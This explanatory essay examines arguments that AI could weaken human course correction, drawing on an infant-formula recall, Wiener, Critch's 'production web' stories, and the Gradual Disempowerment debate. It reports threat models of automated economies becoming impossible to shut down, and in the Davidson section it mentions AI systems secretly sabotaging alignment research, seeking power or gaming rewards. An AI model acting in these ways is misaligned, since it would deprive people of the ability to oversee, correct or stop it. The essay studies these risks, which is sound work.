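# How AI could weaken human ability to correct course in economies and societies of many people and many AI systems

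## How institutions find and reverse their mistakes

Course correction in a society means noticing a harmful error, finding its cause, deciding on a change and carrying it out before the harm is permanent. Companies, public offices and governments do this routinely. Some researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) safety, which studies how AI could cause serious harm, argue that AI could weaken this ability even if no AI system ever seeks power. Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, a classification of the ways AI could harm whole societies, note that most earlier papers on such dangers dealt with one advanced system going wrong. Their classification also includes harm that no one in particular is responsible for, arising from many systems that many firms built for different purposes.

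Judging that argument requires some idea of how successful correction works. Somebody notices the harm, traces its cause, decides what to do, acts, and then checks whether the action worked.

### A recall in five steps

In November 2025 the American company ByHeart recalled its powdered infant formula, which had about 1% of the national market. Some of the powder contained spores of *Clostridium botulinum*, a soil bacterium that produces a nerve toxin in a young baby's gut.

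A California state programme that specialises in infant botulism was the first to notice an unusual rise in cases among babies who had drunk ByHeart infant formula. The federal Food and Drug Administration says it learned of the rise on 6 November. Investigators later extended their case count back to 24 December 2023, although most of the babies fell ill from August 2025 onwards. Detection was slow because symptoms can take weeks to appear, the illness is rare, and nobody had ever linked an outbreak of it to formula.

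Officials began tracing the source by asking caregivers what the babies had eaten in the month before they fell ill, and the answers pointed to the brand. Finding out how the spores got into the powder was much harder, because a single laboratory result can take two weeks or more to confirm. According to the FDA's *Outbreak Investigation of Infant Botulism* (2025), genome sequencing matched bacteria from one lot of organic whole milk powder to bacteria in the finished product and in a sick baby. But the samples contained 17 different strains, and the FDA had not determined a root cause when health officials declared the outbreak over on 26 February 2026.

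The FDA acted before it had that answer, since a rough trace is enough for a decision if it shows what to withdraw. It recommended a recall on 7 November, one day after it learned of the cluster, and warned the public on 8 November. According to HealthDay's *FDA Links ByHeart Baby Formula Outbreak to Milk Powder Ingredient* (2026), ByHeart at first withdrew two lots. It withdrew everything on 11 November. American rules for other consumer products also encourage speed. The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) requires a company to report a possible hazard within 24 hours of obtaining reportable information. Under the fast-track scheme in the CPSC's *How to Conduct a Recall*, a firm that starts a recall within 20 working days ordinarily avoids an official finding on whether its product was defective.

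Acting meant removing the formula from shelves across the country, and the fifth step showed that some had been missed. Healthbeat's *ByHeart baby formula recall* (2025) reports that inspectors made more than 4,000 spot-checks and still found the powder at over 175 locations in 36 states. The FDA sent warning letters to four retailers in December. It was still receiving reports of tins on sale as late as 18 January 2026, 68 days after the full recall.

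The final count was 48 babies, all of whom went to hospital and none of whom died. During the investigation, the FDA asked ByHeart's milk supplier for its other customers, but the supplier's list left out a brand called Nara Organics, according to the Los Angeles Times' *FDA Presses Formula Makers After Two Botulism Outbreaks*. In the spring of 2026, babies who had drunk Nara's formula also developed botulism, with four confirmed cases in three states (Beach 2026, *Federal officials close investigation into outbreak of infant botulism traced to formula*). The FDA says it lacks the evidence to conclude that the shared supplier was the source, so it is not known whether a complete list would have prevented these cases.

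### Who does the correcting

No single body ran all of this. The work involved the two agencies, a state laboratory in New York, an outside laboratory that tested unopened formula for ByHeart, and parents who remembered what they had fed their children. A consumer group was pressing the FDA to test formula itself, and a lawyer for more than 30 families was arguing that the company was responsible regardless of what its supplier had done.

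In a market, customers notice many of the faults in a product because they use it. They don't need to find the cause, because they can buy elsewhere and falling sales will push the firm to investigate. Staff often know about a fault before customers do, and courts can make it more expensive for the firm to ignore. This process works badly when customers cannot detect the fault, as with bacterial spores in tinned food, or when the harm falls on people who never bought the product.

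Someone wrongly refused benefits cannot take the claim to a competing office. Correction depends on appeals, clerks who notice and report odd files, auditors and, as a last resort, a judge who can order the office to reopen the case. Democracies can also correct policy mistakes, though more slowly. Reporters publish what has gone wrong, and voters can remove the government responsible without agreeing on, or even knowing, the exact cause.

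In each of these settings, correction relies on people who are close enough to the harm to see it and who have something the institution needs, such as their money, work or votes.

### Correction time and the harm formula

Correction time is the time from the start of an error to the moment a remedy takes effect. For ByHeart, it was an estimated 688 days, measured from the earliest illness in the extended case count to the full recall, or about 94 days if measured from August 2025, when the illnesses became frequent. The institutions withdrew the whole product five days after hearing of the problem, so by either measure almost all the delay came before they noticed it.

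A correction takes too long if it comes after the point of no return, when people can no longer reverse an error without more harm than they could bear. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, set a stricter test for the most dangerous technologies they consider. They call a change unstoppable if no group of people then alive could halt or reverse it, even if everyone in the group suddenly agreed that it should stop. The first definition also covers cases in which people could physically switch a system off but would go hungry if they did. Some corrections take many years and still come in time. Critch and Krueger mention the Montreal Protocol, the treaty against gases that damage the ozone layer, which governments signed in 1987, 14 years after scientists discovered the damage.

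A simple formula connects correction time to damage:

*harm before correction = decisions per day × error rate × harm per error × correction time in days*

Suppose the clerks in an office make 200 decisions a day and get 2% of them wrong, or four a day. If someone finds the fault after 30 days, the clerks have made 120 wrong decisions. The office then installs software that makes 20,000 decisions a day and gets 0.5% of them wrong, which comes to 100 a day and 3,000 in 30 days. The software's error rate is a quarter of the clerks', but if each error does equal harm, it does 25 times the damage. To keep the total to 120, people would have to correct the software within 1.2 days.

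| | Decisions per day | Share wrong | Wrong per day | Correction time | Wrong in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clerks | 200 | 2% | 4 | 30 days | 120 |
| Software | 20,000 | 0.5% | 100 | 30 days | 3,000 |
| Software, corrected sooner | 20,000 | 0.5% | 100 | 1.2 days | 120 |
| Clerks at the software's volume | 20,000 | 2% | 400 | 30 days | 12,000 |

The last row is a reason to treat the comparison with caution. If the office had to make 20,000 decisions a day anyway, and would otherwise have hired a hundred times as many clerks, then the software has cut the damage to a quarter. The ratio of 25 applies only where automation creates decisions that nobody would have made before, or concentrates in one system decisions that used to be spread over many offices with separate faults.

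The formula also leaves out errors that compound. Suppose that each wrong decision cuts off somebody's benefit, and that the hardship continues every day until the office restores the payment. Early errors then do a month of harm and late ones hardly any, so the total grows with the square of the correction time:

*total days of hardship ≈ wrong decisions per day × (correction time)² ÷ 2*

Over 30 days, this gives about 45,000 days of hardship from the software and 1,800 from the clerks, which is still a ratio of 25. But the software now matches the clerks' 30-day total if people correct it within six days, because a shorter delay both prevents errors and shortens the ones that have already happened. When errors cause new errors, harm can grow faster than the square of the delay, and even a brief delay may be too long. This can happen when one register copies a false entry into ten others,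 or when a fall in prices sets off automatic selling in a market crash.

The formula also omits an advantage of software. The clerks' 120 mistakes probably have many causes, and someone must reopen the files one by one. Three thousand mistakes from one fault in a program are often the same mistake, so an office with good records can find them with one search and correct them with one rerun. A hundred identical complaints a day are also easier to notice than four assorted ones. The higher volume may therefore shorten the correction time, though how much will depend on whether anyone is reading the complaints.

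### Wiener's warning

The mathematician Norbert Wiener, who named the field of cybernetics, raised the problem of timing early, in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). Programs that learned to play checkers could by then beat their own programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play. Wiener allowed that people might in principle eventually understand any machine they build, but he worried that they might understand it too late. Machines remain open to human criticism, he wrote, but "such criticism may be ineffective until long after it is relevant". He compared this to driving, where a car may hit a wall before the driver has had time to see it and react.

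Wiener saw lack of information as a greater weakness than lack of power to act. He described patients with ataxia, who have healthy muscles but cannot stand because they cannot feel the position of their limbs. Similarly, a working off switch is of little use to people who do not know when to press it. In the five steps, this failure occurs at noticing and tracing, before anyone has made a decision.

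His example was a bottle factory that its owner has programmed for maximum productivity. The owner may go bankrupt from a huge stock of unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Those six months are the correction time, and a faster factory would only have made more unsaleable bottles during them.

Wiener argued that if people cannot interfere with a machine once it is running, because it acts too fast and too irrevocably, they had better be quite sure of its purpose. Later writers on AI tend to remember the conclusion of this argument. Critch and Russell, for example, cite him on the difficulty of getting right "the purpose put into the machine". Being able to interfere and getting the purpose right can partly replace each other, since an owner who can step in early can tolerate some mistakes in the instructions.

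Wiener had no data, and his bottle factory example is less convincing than it looks. An owner who walked through the warehouse would have noticed the unsold bottles within weeks. The delay came from poor reporting, and a firm can automate its stock reports as readily as its bottle-making. His argument is strongest where automation speeds up the work but not the checking of it.

### Neighbouring dangers and four suspected causes

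A principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf an AI system acts. An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions over many steps, such as buying, writing code or negotiating, with little supervision. An aligned AI system reliably does what its principal intends, and a misaligned one does not. Critch and Krueger define alignment more broadly, so that a system can also be aligned with the values of humanity as a whole. The narrower definition separates two easily confused questions: whether each system serves its principal, and whether the result is good for everybody else. The difference is clearest in a multi-principal, multi-agent setting, where many principals each use AI systems that interact with one another.

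Losing the ability to correct mistakes is a form of what Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, describes as gradual loss of control. This process is unintentional and involves many agents, and small disruptions add up until some event causes a weakened society to collapse. Chin treats an AI takeover, by contrast, as a sudden loss of control in which one highly capable system carries out plans that end in catastrophe. The gradual kind also includes gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence step by step as AI replaces their participation, and Critch's imagined "production web" of automated companies that trade with one another and need nothing from people.

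Misuse requires somebody who wants to do harm, such as a criminal group or a hostile state, so a society that can still correct its mistakes has someone to pursue. When power is concentrated, a few people keep control and most lose it, but those few may remain fully able to correct mistakes that hurt themselves. Chin acknowledges that the dangers can make one another worse, and a public that has become slow to notice errors would presumably be slow to notice a seizure of power too.

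Researchers suspect that AI could weaken people's ability to correct institutional mistakes in four ways. AI systems may act so fast that errors pile up before anyone can step in. They may leave no record of their reasoning that people can follow, which would hide the causes of errors. Firms and public offices may come to depend on them so heavily that removing a harmful system would do more harm than keeping it. And as AI systems take over paid work, institutions may stop needing the people whose complaints, strikes and resignations used to force them to change.

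## The case that control erodes without anyone seeking it

The researchers who make this case assume that many firms, public offices and governments each hand work to AI systems that do roughly what their owners want. They argue that people could become unable to undo the combined result even if none of the systems is malicious or faulty.

### From one machine to many

Critch and Krueger treat every use of AI as delegation and classify cases by how many people and how many AI systems are involved. In the simplest case, one person, or an institution united enough to act like one, delegates to a single system. At the other extreme, many people with different aims delegate to many systems at once. They found it understandable that most research had focused on one person and one system, because making a machine do what even one person wants is already hard.

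They doubt this simple arrangement would last. Suppose a laboratory builds a powerful system that reliably obeys it. Outsiders will want a share of the control. The builders may disagree about how to use the system, particularly if they never expected to succeed and so never settled the matter. They can sell copies for profit, and rival laboratories that have seen what the system can do will try to build their own. Success with one system therefore soon leads to many owners with many systems, and the original solution does not cover how those systems interact.

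Critch and Krueger use a thought experiment to show how useful tools in many hands could still end badly. They imagine that ten years from now, half of humanity can think a thousand times faster than today. Science and diplomacy might advance rapidly. But if the industries that gained most happened to be polluting ones, they could wreck the environment very quickly, and the upheaval might tempt some groups to seize power. The environmental harm could occur without ill will, because some people would make decisions a thousand times faster while the slower half of the population, presumably including half of the inspectors, would take as long as before to notice the damage.

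Critch and Krueger also describe the hopeful view that people would manage many powerful systems through ordinary coordination. They mention the internet's technical standards, which a community of engineers with no formal hierarchy settles by rough consensus. Their counterexample is the First World War, in which commanders had machine guns and mustard gas but no tactics suited to them. Without choosing between the two views, they argue only that it is wise to work on the problem before anyone needs the solution.

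Their strictest term is "prepotent" AI. A prepotent technology must change the Earth at least as much as humanity has so far, including through farming and industry. The change must also be unstoppable in the strict sense described earlier, even by people who all agree to stop it. Being able to steer it a little does not count as stopping it. The condition about agreement excludes ordinary political failure. If the world kept burning coal because governments could not agree on a limit, it would be failing to correct itself, but coal would not be prepotent.

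An economy could meet this definition, because Critch and Krueger use "AI system" for any collection of automated decision-making units, whether or not the units cooperate or share a maker. A system can also become prepotent while in use, for example if people become less able to control it. It does not need to be very intelligent, just as a virus can kill a far more complex organism by copying itself faster than the immune system can respond.

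Critch and Krueger argue that an unstoppable change would probably be harmful because people are fragile. People need oxygen, liquid water, complex food and a narrow range of temperatures, whereas machines can already work under the sea and on Mars. Most large changes to the Earth, if sustained long enough, would remove something people need. The argument is weakest where they compare an arbitrary prepotent system to an arbitrary planet, because people build industries deliberately and most firms want their customers to survive. Critch and Krueger accept that coordinated care would reduce the danger, but leave open how much would be enough. They cite Charles Perrow's theory that complex, tightly connected systems should be expected to fail, but also studies of hazardous organisations that have operated for decades without incident.

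Two of the social conditions on their list of dangers bear directly on course correction. One is "economic displacement", in which companies that run without people outcompete the rest. Idealists might set up such companies hoping to make finance or supply chains more efficient and transparent, and automated mines and forestry firms might later supply them with raw materials. If the companies could then sustain and expand an economy by themselves, people would lose their bargaining power, because the companies would no longer need them to work, buy or sell. Since nobody would have launched this economy as a whole, probably nobody would have made sure that all of it was safe.

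"Human enfeeblement" means that people become weaker in mind or body because machines do their work or interfere with them. They might then mismanage dangerous technologies left by earlier generations. Critch and Krueger recommend tracking attention span, numeracy, literacy and working memory so that a general decline would be noticed. Some such research exists on the internet and health, but they point out that most of it is observational, so it is hard to tell what causes what.

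### Processes that survive a change of cast

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) focuses on the processes that machines take part in rather than on the machines themselves. A robust agent-agnostic process tends to continue no matter which people, firms or machines carry out its steps.

Critch's everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one walker gets distracted, the others carry on and the straggler catches up, so the process is robust. Whoever is at the front tends to choose the route, but different people may lead at different times, so the process is also agnostic about who leads. To keep one member away from the restaurant, it may be easier to change the whole group's mind than to persuade that person to stay behind. He suspects that the same is true of some dangerous processes involving AI. Aligning or shutting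 down one system or company might not stop them, and might even be harder than changing the structure in which all the companies operate.

Such a process lasts because something keeps bringing it back on course. In an economy, competition does this. A firm that refuses a cheaper method loses business to one that adopts it, whatever their managers think of the method. Critch advises against treating the process as an agent with its own wishes. He does not think all such processes are harmful, and he recommends learning from organisations that handle hazardous equipment reliably, partly through routines that do not depend on particular staff.

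He also applies the idea to war. Two countries each threaten total retaliation and use AI to detect an attack. In one version, a malfunctioning detector launches the retaliation automatically. In another, it gives false information to officers, who obey their public orders to retaliate. Both versions end in catastrophe. A more accurate detector would make this less likely, but putting people back into the procedure makes no difference, because their orders leave them nothing to decide.

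### The production web

The production web is Critch's fictional example of such a process in a whole economy. AI researchers publish a way of combining language skills with planning, and competing software companies turn it into assistants for managers. Managers soon find that the assistant can run their staff directly. Firms that keep people in charge fall behind, so automation spreads through nearly every industry. At this point people fail to notice a problem because there is hardly any harm to see. Goods become cheaper, departing workers receive generous retirement packages and, in the 2023 retelling by Critch and Russell, the average quality of life improves in almost every country. Firms see none of the angry customers or falling sales that normally alert them to their mistakes.

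Highly automated companies in materials, construction, real estate and utilities then begin to trade mainly with one another, because they can close deals faster that way. Together with robotic factories, they can make everything they need without outside companies. Regulators who suspect that something is wrong now also cannot trace what the companies are pursuing. The companies' aims exist only as large sets of numbers produced by training, and once the companies stop using human-run banks, auditors have no payment records to follow.

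People next fail at deciding what to do. Board members worry, but they cannot tell whether the companies are serving people or merely keeping them content. Courts are little help, because competition law in the story judges companies by whether consumers benefit, and consumers plainly do. By the time people are certain that the companies' aims conflict with human survival, they cannot act effectively, because the companies' sites are everywhere, well defended and necessary for basic needs. People are now united, as the definition of prepotence allows, but they still cannot stop the companies, which go on using up farmland, drinking water and oxygen until humanity dies out. No remedy ever takes effect, so people never reach the step of checking whether one worked.

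Critch tells the story four times with different details.

| Version | What is automated first | Money and oversight | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managers first | Management | Companies switch to digital currencies and auditors lose the trail | Years |
| Engineers first | Software engineering | The same | Years |
| Banks adapt | Management | Some banks automate to keep up; governments demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules attract the companies | Years |
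| Software organisations | Deal-making | Organisations that exist only as software trade in a new digital currency; free houses and gifts weaken opposition | Months |

In all four versions, control passes from people to machines, human institutions fall behind, and people die out. The outcome is the same whether managers or engineers lose their jobs first, and whether automated banks replace human-run ones or human-run banks automate themselves.

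The version in which banks adapt is the most relevant to course correction, because its governments try a remedy. They require companies and banks to report what they spend and how it will benefit society. Countries with looser rules then boom, and the stricter ones either relax theirs or decline in importance. A strict government that checked whether its policy was working would see poor growth figures and might well conclude that the rules were the mistake, so checking would make matters worse. When citizens finally ask for a shutdown, governments find that it would take a civil war against the companies and the people who depend on them.

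The fastest version is a poorer illustration of control eroding without anyone seeking it, because it is close to an ordinary takeover story with many machines in place of one. In it, software organisations leak information to push companies into deals, and lethal drones visit some heads of state to get them to give up their nuclear weapons.

### Harm without a culprit

Critch and Russell classify harms by who is accountable. They put the production web under "diffusion of responsibility", the category for harms from technology that no single united group, such as a company or an army, was mainly responsible for creating. Their real-world example is the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading programs from many companies knocked more than a trillion dollars off the American stock market within minutes. The crash is evidence that harm can occur without a culprit, but because people reversed the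 damage afterwards, it isn't evidence that such harm can be impossible to correct.

In another of their stories, which involves no self-sufficient economy, a free program predicts from public information whether someone is likely to be arrested within a year. Employers use it to screen applicants, so innocent people who resemble past offenders cannot find work, and some of them steal to live. The police also use the program, which leads them to suspect and arrest more of the unemployed. News of those arrests then feeds into the next predictions. The error would be very hard to trace because the predictions come true, so an auditor who compared them with the arrests would probably judge the program accurate.

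Critch and Russell summarize the production web in four steps. AI spreads while it is helping its users. Competition then leads institutions to gradually hand over control, because automation makes them faster and because automated companies prefer to deal with one another. People cannot agree on when or how much to slow this down. Once the companies can supply one another with everything they need, neither production nor consumption gives them a reason to protect people, and they eventually do harm.

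The companies change from useful to harmful so gradually that the people in the story can hardly see it happening. In the best ending Critch and Russell offer, people do shut the companies down, but then suffer decades of economic dislocation and possibly famine. Many people would say that the point of no return had passed before the shutdown, since it depends on how much hardship people could bear.

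Critch and Russell argue that people can lose control of an industry they built, citing fossil fuels and, for many years, tobacco, both of which governments found very hard to regulate. But people filled every role in those industries, from the executives who lobbied to the customers who wanted the product. The examples therefore support the claim that a society can struggle to stop something harmful that it depends on, but not the further claim that an economy could manage without people.

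Critch and Russell conclude that auditing companies individually will not be enough, because any one company may be unable to notice a pattern that arises from all of them together. They want one or more institutions to watch how computer systems interact worldwide and to assess whether humanity can still shut down or redirect the automated part of the economy. They model this on food and drug regulation. People can't perceive a small amount of lead in one meal, but it can accumulate over many meals and cause serious harm, so they rely on a regulator to test for it.

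### Why the economy, culture and the state may not correct one another

All this may seem to leave out politics. If companies go wrong, voters can have them regulated, and if a government goes wrong, the public can turn against it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, take on this objection directly. They argue that human influence could drain away even while each AI system correctly follows the instructions it has. Their case rests on six claims:

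1. Large social systems such as markets and governments broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. People keep these systems on their side through deliberate acts, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and also because the systems need human work and thought ("implicit alignment").
3. If AI takes over the work and thought, people's influence weakens in both respects.
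4. Where a system already rewards results that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
5. The systems depend on one another, so a failure in one can make the others worse.
6. If several of them drift away from human interests together, people could lose all meaningful influence, and in the end even the means to feed themselves.

The economy, culture and the state influence one another, but this influence doesn't inherently favour human interests. An industry can lobby the parliament that regulates it, for example. The tobacco industry spent decades using its wealth to influence policy and public attitudes. Cultural movements have justified legal and economic discrimination, and states have used their control of information to legitimise seizing property. Kulveit and colleagues infer that a failure in one system will spread to others. If people lose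 influence over the economy sooner than over the state, companies will have the means and motive to influence the state.

The same connections can also carry corrections, so the argument needs a reason to expect the pressure to run mainly in one direction. Kulveit and colleagues point to incentives that affect the economy, culture and the state. Companies that build AI can protect future profits by resisting some kinds of regulation. States want the economic and strategic benefits before their rivals get them. Some people who have intense relationships with AI systems would like others to stop disapproving. None of them needs to be part of a plan, and Kulveit and colleagues expect all these incentives to grow as AI becomes more useful. This judgement about the balance of pressures is plausible, but it would be wrong if the harms also became more obvious and gave people stronger reasons to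 resist.

Kulveit and colleagues' argument about "shifted burdens" is harder to answer, because it applies even when a remedy works. Suppose that automation deprives most people of their wages, and a government keeps everyone fed by taxing the profits of AI companies and paying every citizen an income. The government used to rely largely on taxes from its citizens' work, so it needed them to be productive and reasonably cooperative. They consider this need crucial to keeping democratic governments accountable. Once the money comes from AI companies, citizens lose their economic power over the government and depend on it for their income, which gives it power over them. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states that live on oil revenue and can be less responsive to their people.

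Other remedies reduce the risk in one part of society but increase it in another. A state might regulate AI-made news and entertainment to protect people from manipulation, but it would then have unusual power over how they understand the world, including how they judge the state. People might respond by taking more direct control of the government, which would make it more susceptible to whatever AI-made culture had led them to believe.

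Redistribution could therefore protect people from one harm while making them less able to correct the next. They could still see the government's mistakes, but they would have little it needed apart from their votes. How much those votes would achieve depends on how much the need for labour has restrained governments, which is disputed.

The loss of influence might also be hard to notice. People could become richer in absolute terms while making a shrinking share of economic decisions, and the usual statistics would show a thriving economy. In Kulveit and colleagues' simplified model, wages rise during the early stages of automation and collapse before it is complete, so anyone relying on wages as a warning would at first be reassured. The researchers suggest watching AI's share of economic output, the proportion of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, and the complexity of new laws.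 They admit that many of these systems have no outside reference point for measuring how well they serve people. They conclude that the process "may subvert our traditional mechanisms for course-correction", although they believe that people can still intervene.

### Argument, fiction and probability

Critch and Krueger argue that powerful systems will multiply and that an economy without people could become unstoppable, but they say they are not predicting their scenarios. The production web is fiction in every version. Critch suggests that if readers find it easy to imagine, that is probably because its market forces seem realistic. But a story is also easy to imagine when its author leaves out the points where someone might have intervened. Telling the production web story four ways shows that the ending does not depend on one exact sequence of events. All four versions still assume that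 competition stays intense and that nobody manages to restrain it, and a critic would dispute those assumptions.

Kulveit and colleagues rely less on stories and more on mechanisms and historical examples. They also presented the argument at the International Conference on Machine Learning in *Position* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), a position paper. Such papers argue for a view and need not report an experiment.

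None of these works estimates a probability from data. Kulveit and colleagues quote a figure from a 2024 essay by Critch, but it is his personal belief. He saw a 50% chance that humanity would gradually cede control of the Earth to AI in a way that led to human extinction, and he placed four-fifths of that probability between 2030 and 2040. The works also come from a small group of people. Critch wrote or co-wrote the 2020 report, the 2021 essay and the 2023 taxonomy, and Krueger is an author of both the 2020 report and *Gradual Disempowerment*. Agreement among these works is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between separate teams would be.

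Mainstream safety research nevertheless includes the idea. In May 2026, more than 100 people from 13 countries, including staff of AI companies and government safety institutes, attended a meeting organised by Singapore to agree on research priorities. They defined loss of control to include people passively giving it up as well as machines actively undermining it. They accept that this could happen gradually, as AI systems gain economic, cultural and governmental influence, but devote only a few lines to the possibility. They describe tests for specific abilities in individual AI agents, such as copying themselves or resisting shutdown, but for the gradual process they recommend studying how it works and having informed discussions about how people can keep meaningful control over institutions. They consider assessing loss-of-control risks in general to be more prediction than empirical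 science.

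## The case that people keep the power to correct

People who doubt this argument also disagree with one another. Some accept that humanity could lose influence step by step, but see this as another route to misaligned AI and power concentration, which already worry them. Some expect AI to make mistakes easier to notice and trace. Others think AI will spread too slowly to overwhelm the institutions that correct mistakes. These views need separate answers because they assume different futures. For example, people who place their hope in AI advisers assume machines far more capable than any person, while the best-known proponents of the slow-adoption view consider the usual idea of superintelligence incoherent.

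### A new route to familiar dangers

The researcher Tom Davidson spent a couple of days on *Gradual Disempowerment* and published his objections as rough notes, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). He is persuaded by the paper's argument that cultures have had to keep people alive and productive to survive, which has limited how harmful cultures could become, and that this limit disappears once machines do the productive work. He also accepts that people could lose power without any AI system setting out to take it.

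He disagrees about who would lose control. If AI systems neglect what people want, he would call the cause misalignment. If they serve people, he expects those who own and direct them to stay in charge, with income from capital replacing wages. That would concentrate power, which he considers a serious danger, but he doubts that the owners would lose control too. Perhaps a few dozen people run the leading AI companies and the dominant states, and he cannot see why they would compete so fiercely, or accept such extreme cultural change, that they gave up their own power. He thinks this could happen, but guesses that it is about a tenth as likely as extreme power concentration or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. Like Critch's 50%, this figure is a personal judgement with no data behind it.

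Davidson extends the argument to culture, where AI may produce most news and entertainment but people with money will still choose what to consume. He expects people exploited by harmful products to do visibly badly, and others to copy those who are flourishing. In a comment on the post, Kulveit objects that culture largely determines what people want, so whoever produces most of it shapes demand as well as supply. Another commenter doubts that this power is unlimited, and argues that the court of Louis XVI read Voltaire, despite his hostility to it, because few writers on its own side were as witty. With AI, a group that paid for only 1% of the content might make it about as entertaining as the other 99%, and readers could choose whichever they found more appealing.

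Even if Davidson is right about the owners, they would have little reason to correct mistakes that harmed only other people, because they would no longer need those people's work. Davidson agrees that power could become this concentrated without a coup if elites let markets and cultural change continue unchecked. His objection therefore narrows the claim from all of humanity to nearly all of it.

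Part of the dispute is about the word "aligned". Kulveit says the convincing scenarios of gradual disempowerment could happen without misalignment if "aligned" means that a system does what its developer wants and handles conflicts between those wants tolerably well. They would require misalignment only if the word meant something much more ambitious, such as carrying out what humanity as a whole would want on reflection. Davidson replied that even under Kulveit's modest definition, he would worry much less about gradual disempowerment than about AI that seeks power. They still disagree under that definition because Kulveit expects obedient systems to serve companies and states at people's expense, whereas Davidson expects the people at the top to see this coming and change the instructions.

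Davidson also questions whether partial misalignment could last. The AI systems would have to be good enough not to seize power, yet bad enough to go on neglecting human interests for years. During those years, he expects people to set millions of superintelligent systems to work on alignment, each thinking more than a hundred times as fast as a person. He considers what might follow:

- If the systems are aligned enough to make some progress, they help to build better-aligned successors, which make further progress.
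- If they secretly sabotage the research, they are seeking power, and the danger is an ordinary AI takeover.
- If they care only about earning their rewards, they have no reason to hide their failure to help. People would probably notice and try to fix it, though they might end up with a system that does seek power.

He admits that partial misalignment might persist anyway, for instance because it gets harder to work out what people would want on reflection as the economy becomes more complex. His argument also depends on machines that can do original research. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor concluded in August 2026 that AI agents could not yet do open-ended AI research, according to *At a glance*, a list of their essays. They describe their two case studies as early evidence. A more damaging objection comes from a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*,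 who expects safe systems to perform much worse than unsafe ones. Competing firms could then decline to use a solution to alignment even if researchers found one.

Davidson suggests leaving much of the work on this problem until later. A coup or an AI takeover might become obvious only when it was too late to resist, so people have to prepare in advance. A gradual loss of influence would take longer. Researchers would understand it much better once it had begun, and they could use powerful AI to respond. If everyone were losing power, everyone would also have a reason to stop it.

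This is good advice only if people recognise the loss while it is happening. Officials took months to notice the ByHeart illnesses in babies, and a gradual loss of influence would be much harder to spot. Some of the work is hard to postpone, because people can't measure a decline in their influence later unless they know how much they had at the start.

### Advisers that could see trouble coming

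An AI adviser that understood the economy better than any person could help people notice problems and trace their causes faster. A minister might ask whether the state could still cancel an automated system ten years after installing it. A shareholder might ask whether a reorganisation would make her vote worthless. Both would have reason enough to ask because they want to keep their own power, and neither would need anyone else's cooperation. Davidson relies heavily on this, and expects the heads of states and companies to want truthful AI and be able to get it. He also thinks that giving every citizen an AI system to represent their political interests could fix many of the problems of overseeing a government.

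He thinks people can hand over decisions without losing control. Human decision-makers are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and he thinks that in a world of superintelligent AI, letting them make big decisions might be like letting a ten-year-old do it. An aligned system that understood the problem better could achieve more of what people want. People would make fewer decisions but have more effective control, so refusing to hand over power could be a grave mistake. He does not think competition would prevent this. An owner could tell his AI systems to make as much money as possible, never check on them, and still decide how to spend the proceeds.

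But an owner who never checks his AI systems relies on them to notice problems as well as do the work. He loses nothing if the systems are as good as he believes, but if they share a flaw with the system he would consult about them, perhaps because the same company built both, there may be nobody left to find it. Wiener warned that people who cannot step in early need to be surer of their instructions.

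Good advice also has to reach someone who will act on it. One commenter asks Davidson why political leaders so often appoint or listen to bad advisers today. Davidson grants that AI advisers might give too little warning when the danger is a future much worse than it could have been, rather than one in which everyone dies. Even a leader who fully understood the warning might ignore it. One of the paper's authors imagines people accepting a bargain in which they stay rich and powerful for a hundred years, after which their AI can do what it likes with what they owned. Rivals would find it harder to refuse such terms as more people accepted them.

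Companies might not sell truthful AI advisers at all. Davidson found this possibility more convincing than he had expected when he tried to make the best case against his own view. Customers may prefer AI that flatters them and their political side. Companies would then supply it, and stop offering systems whose honest answers made the companies look bad. Governments would want AI that justified what they were already doing. A few people might still consult truthful systems, but everyone else would treat their warnings as attacks.

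Davidson doubts that the market would go this far. AI has to be truthful wherever people can check its answers, and that honesty may carry over to questions they can't check. Whether it carries over matters a great deal because the long-term effects of handing over power are among the hardest things to check in advance. Employees of AI companies would also have strong reasons to want truthful systems for themselves.

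Personal representatives would also face stronger opponents. Somebody who sues a large company today may face a more expensive legal team, but its members are still people, and her own lawyer may outwit them. If both sides rely on AI, the company can buy more computing power and use a more capable system. It can also run thousands of copies that share information and pursue a single aim, while the representatives of a million citizens have to reconcile many different aims. People would still be better off with representatives than without them. But keeping the contest fair would probably require the state to limit what the richer side could use, and citizens also need their representatives to watch the state.

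It is also unclear whose orders a government's AI should follow. If it serves the state as an institution, Kulveit expects officials to end up rubber-stamping its decisions. If it serves one person, such as the president, a republic turns into a personal dictatorship, which he thinks citizens and the rest of the state would fight. He warns that people can keep formal power long after they have lost real power, as British monarchs have. Officials still collect taxes in the king's name, but he has little say over them.

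A commenter replies that kings did not lose their power quietly. Charles I was beheaded after he defied Parliament, James II lost his throne, and later British kings gave way after seeing what happened to Louis XVI. This history gives some support to Davidson's belief that powerful people notice when they are losing control and resist, but it gives less reason to think they will succeed.

### Time to adapt

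In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that society will have time to respond to AI. They compare it to electricity and the internet, and expect its economic and social effects to take decades. Laboratories invent methods, firms turn them into products, people start using the products, and organisations and laws gradually adapt. Each stage has its own speed limits, so a sudden advance in a laboratory need not cause sudden change elsewhere.

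Electricity is their main historical example. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, productivity statistics showed little benefit. Factory owners gained much only after they redesigned whole buildings around production lines, reorganised the work and changed how they hired and trained staff. The early figures for generative AI also look less dramatic when adjusted for how much people use it. In August 2024, 40% of American adults were using it, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

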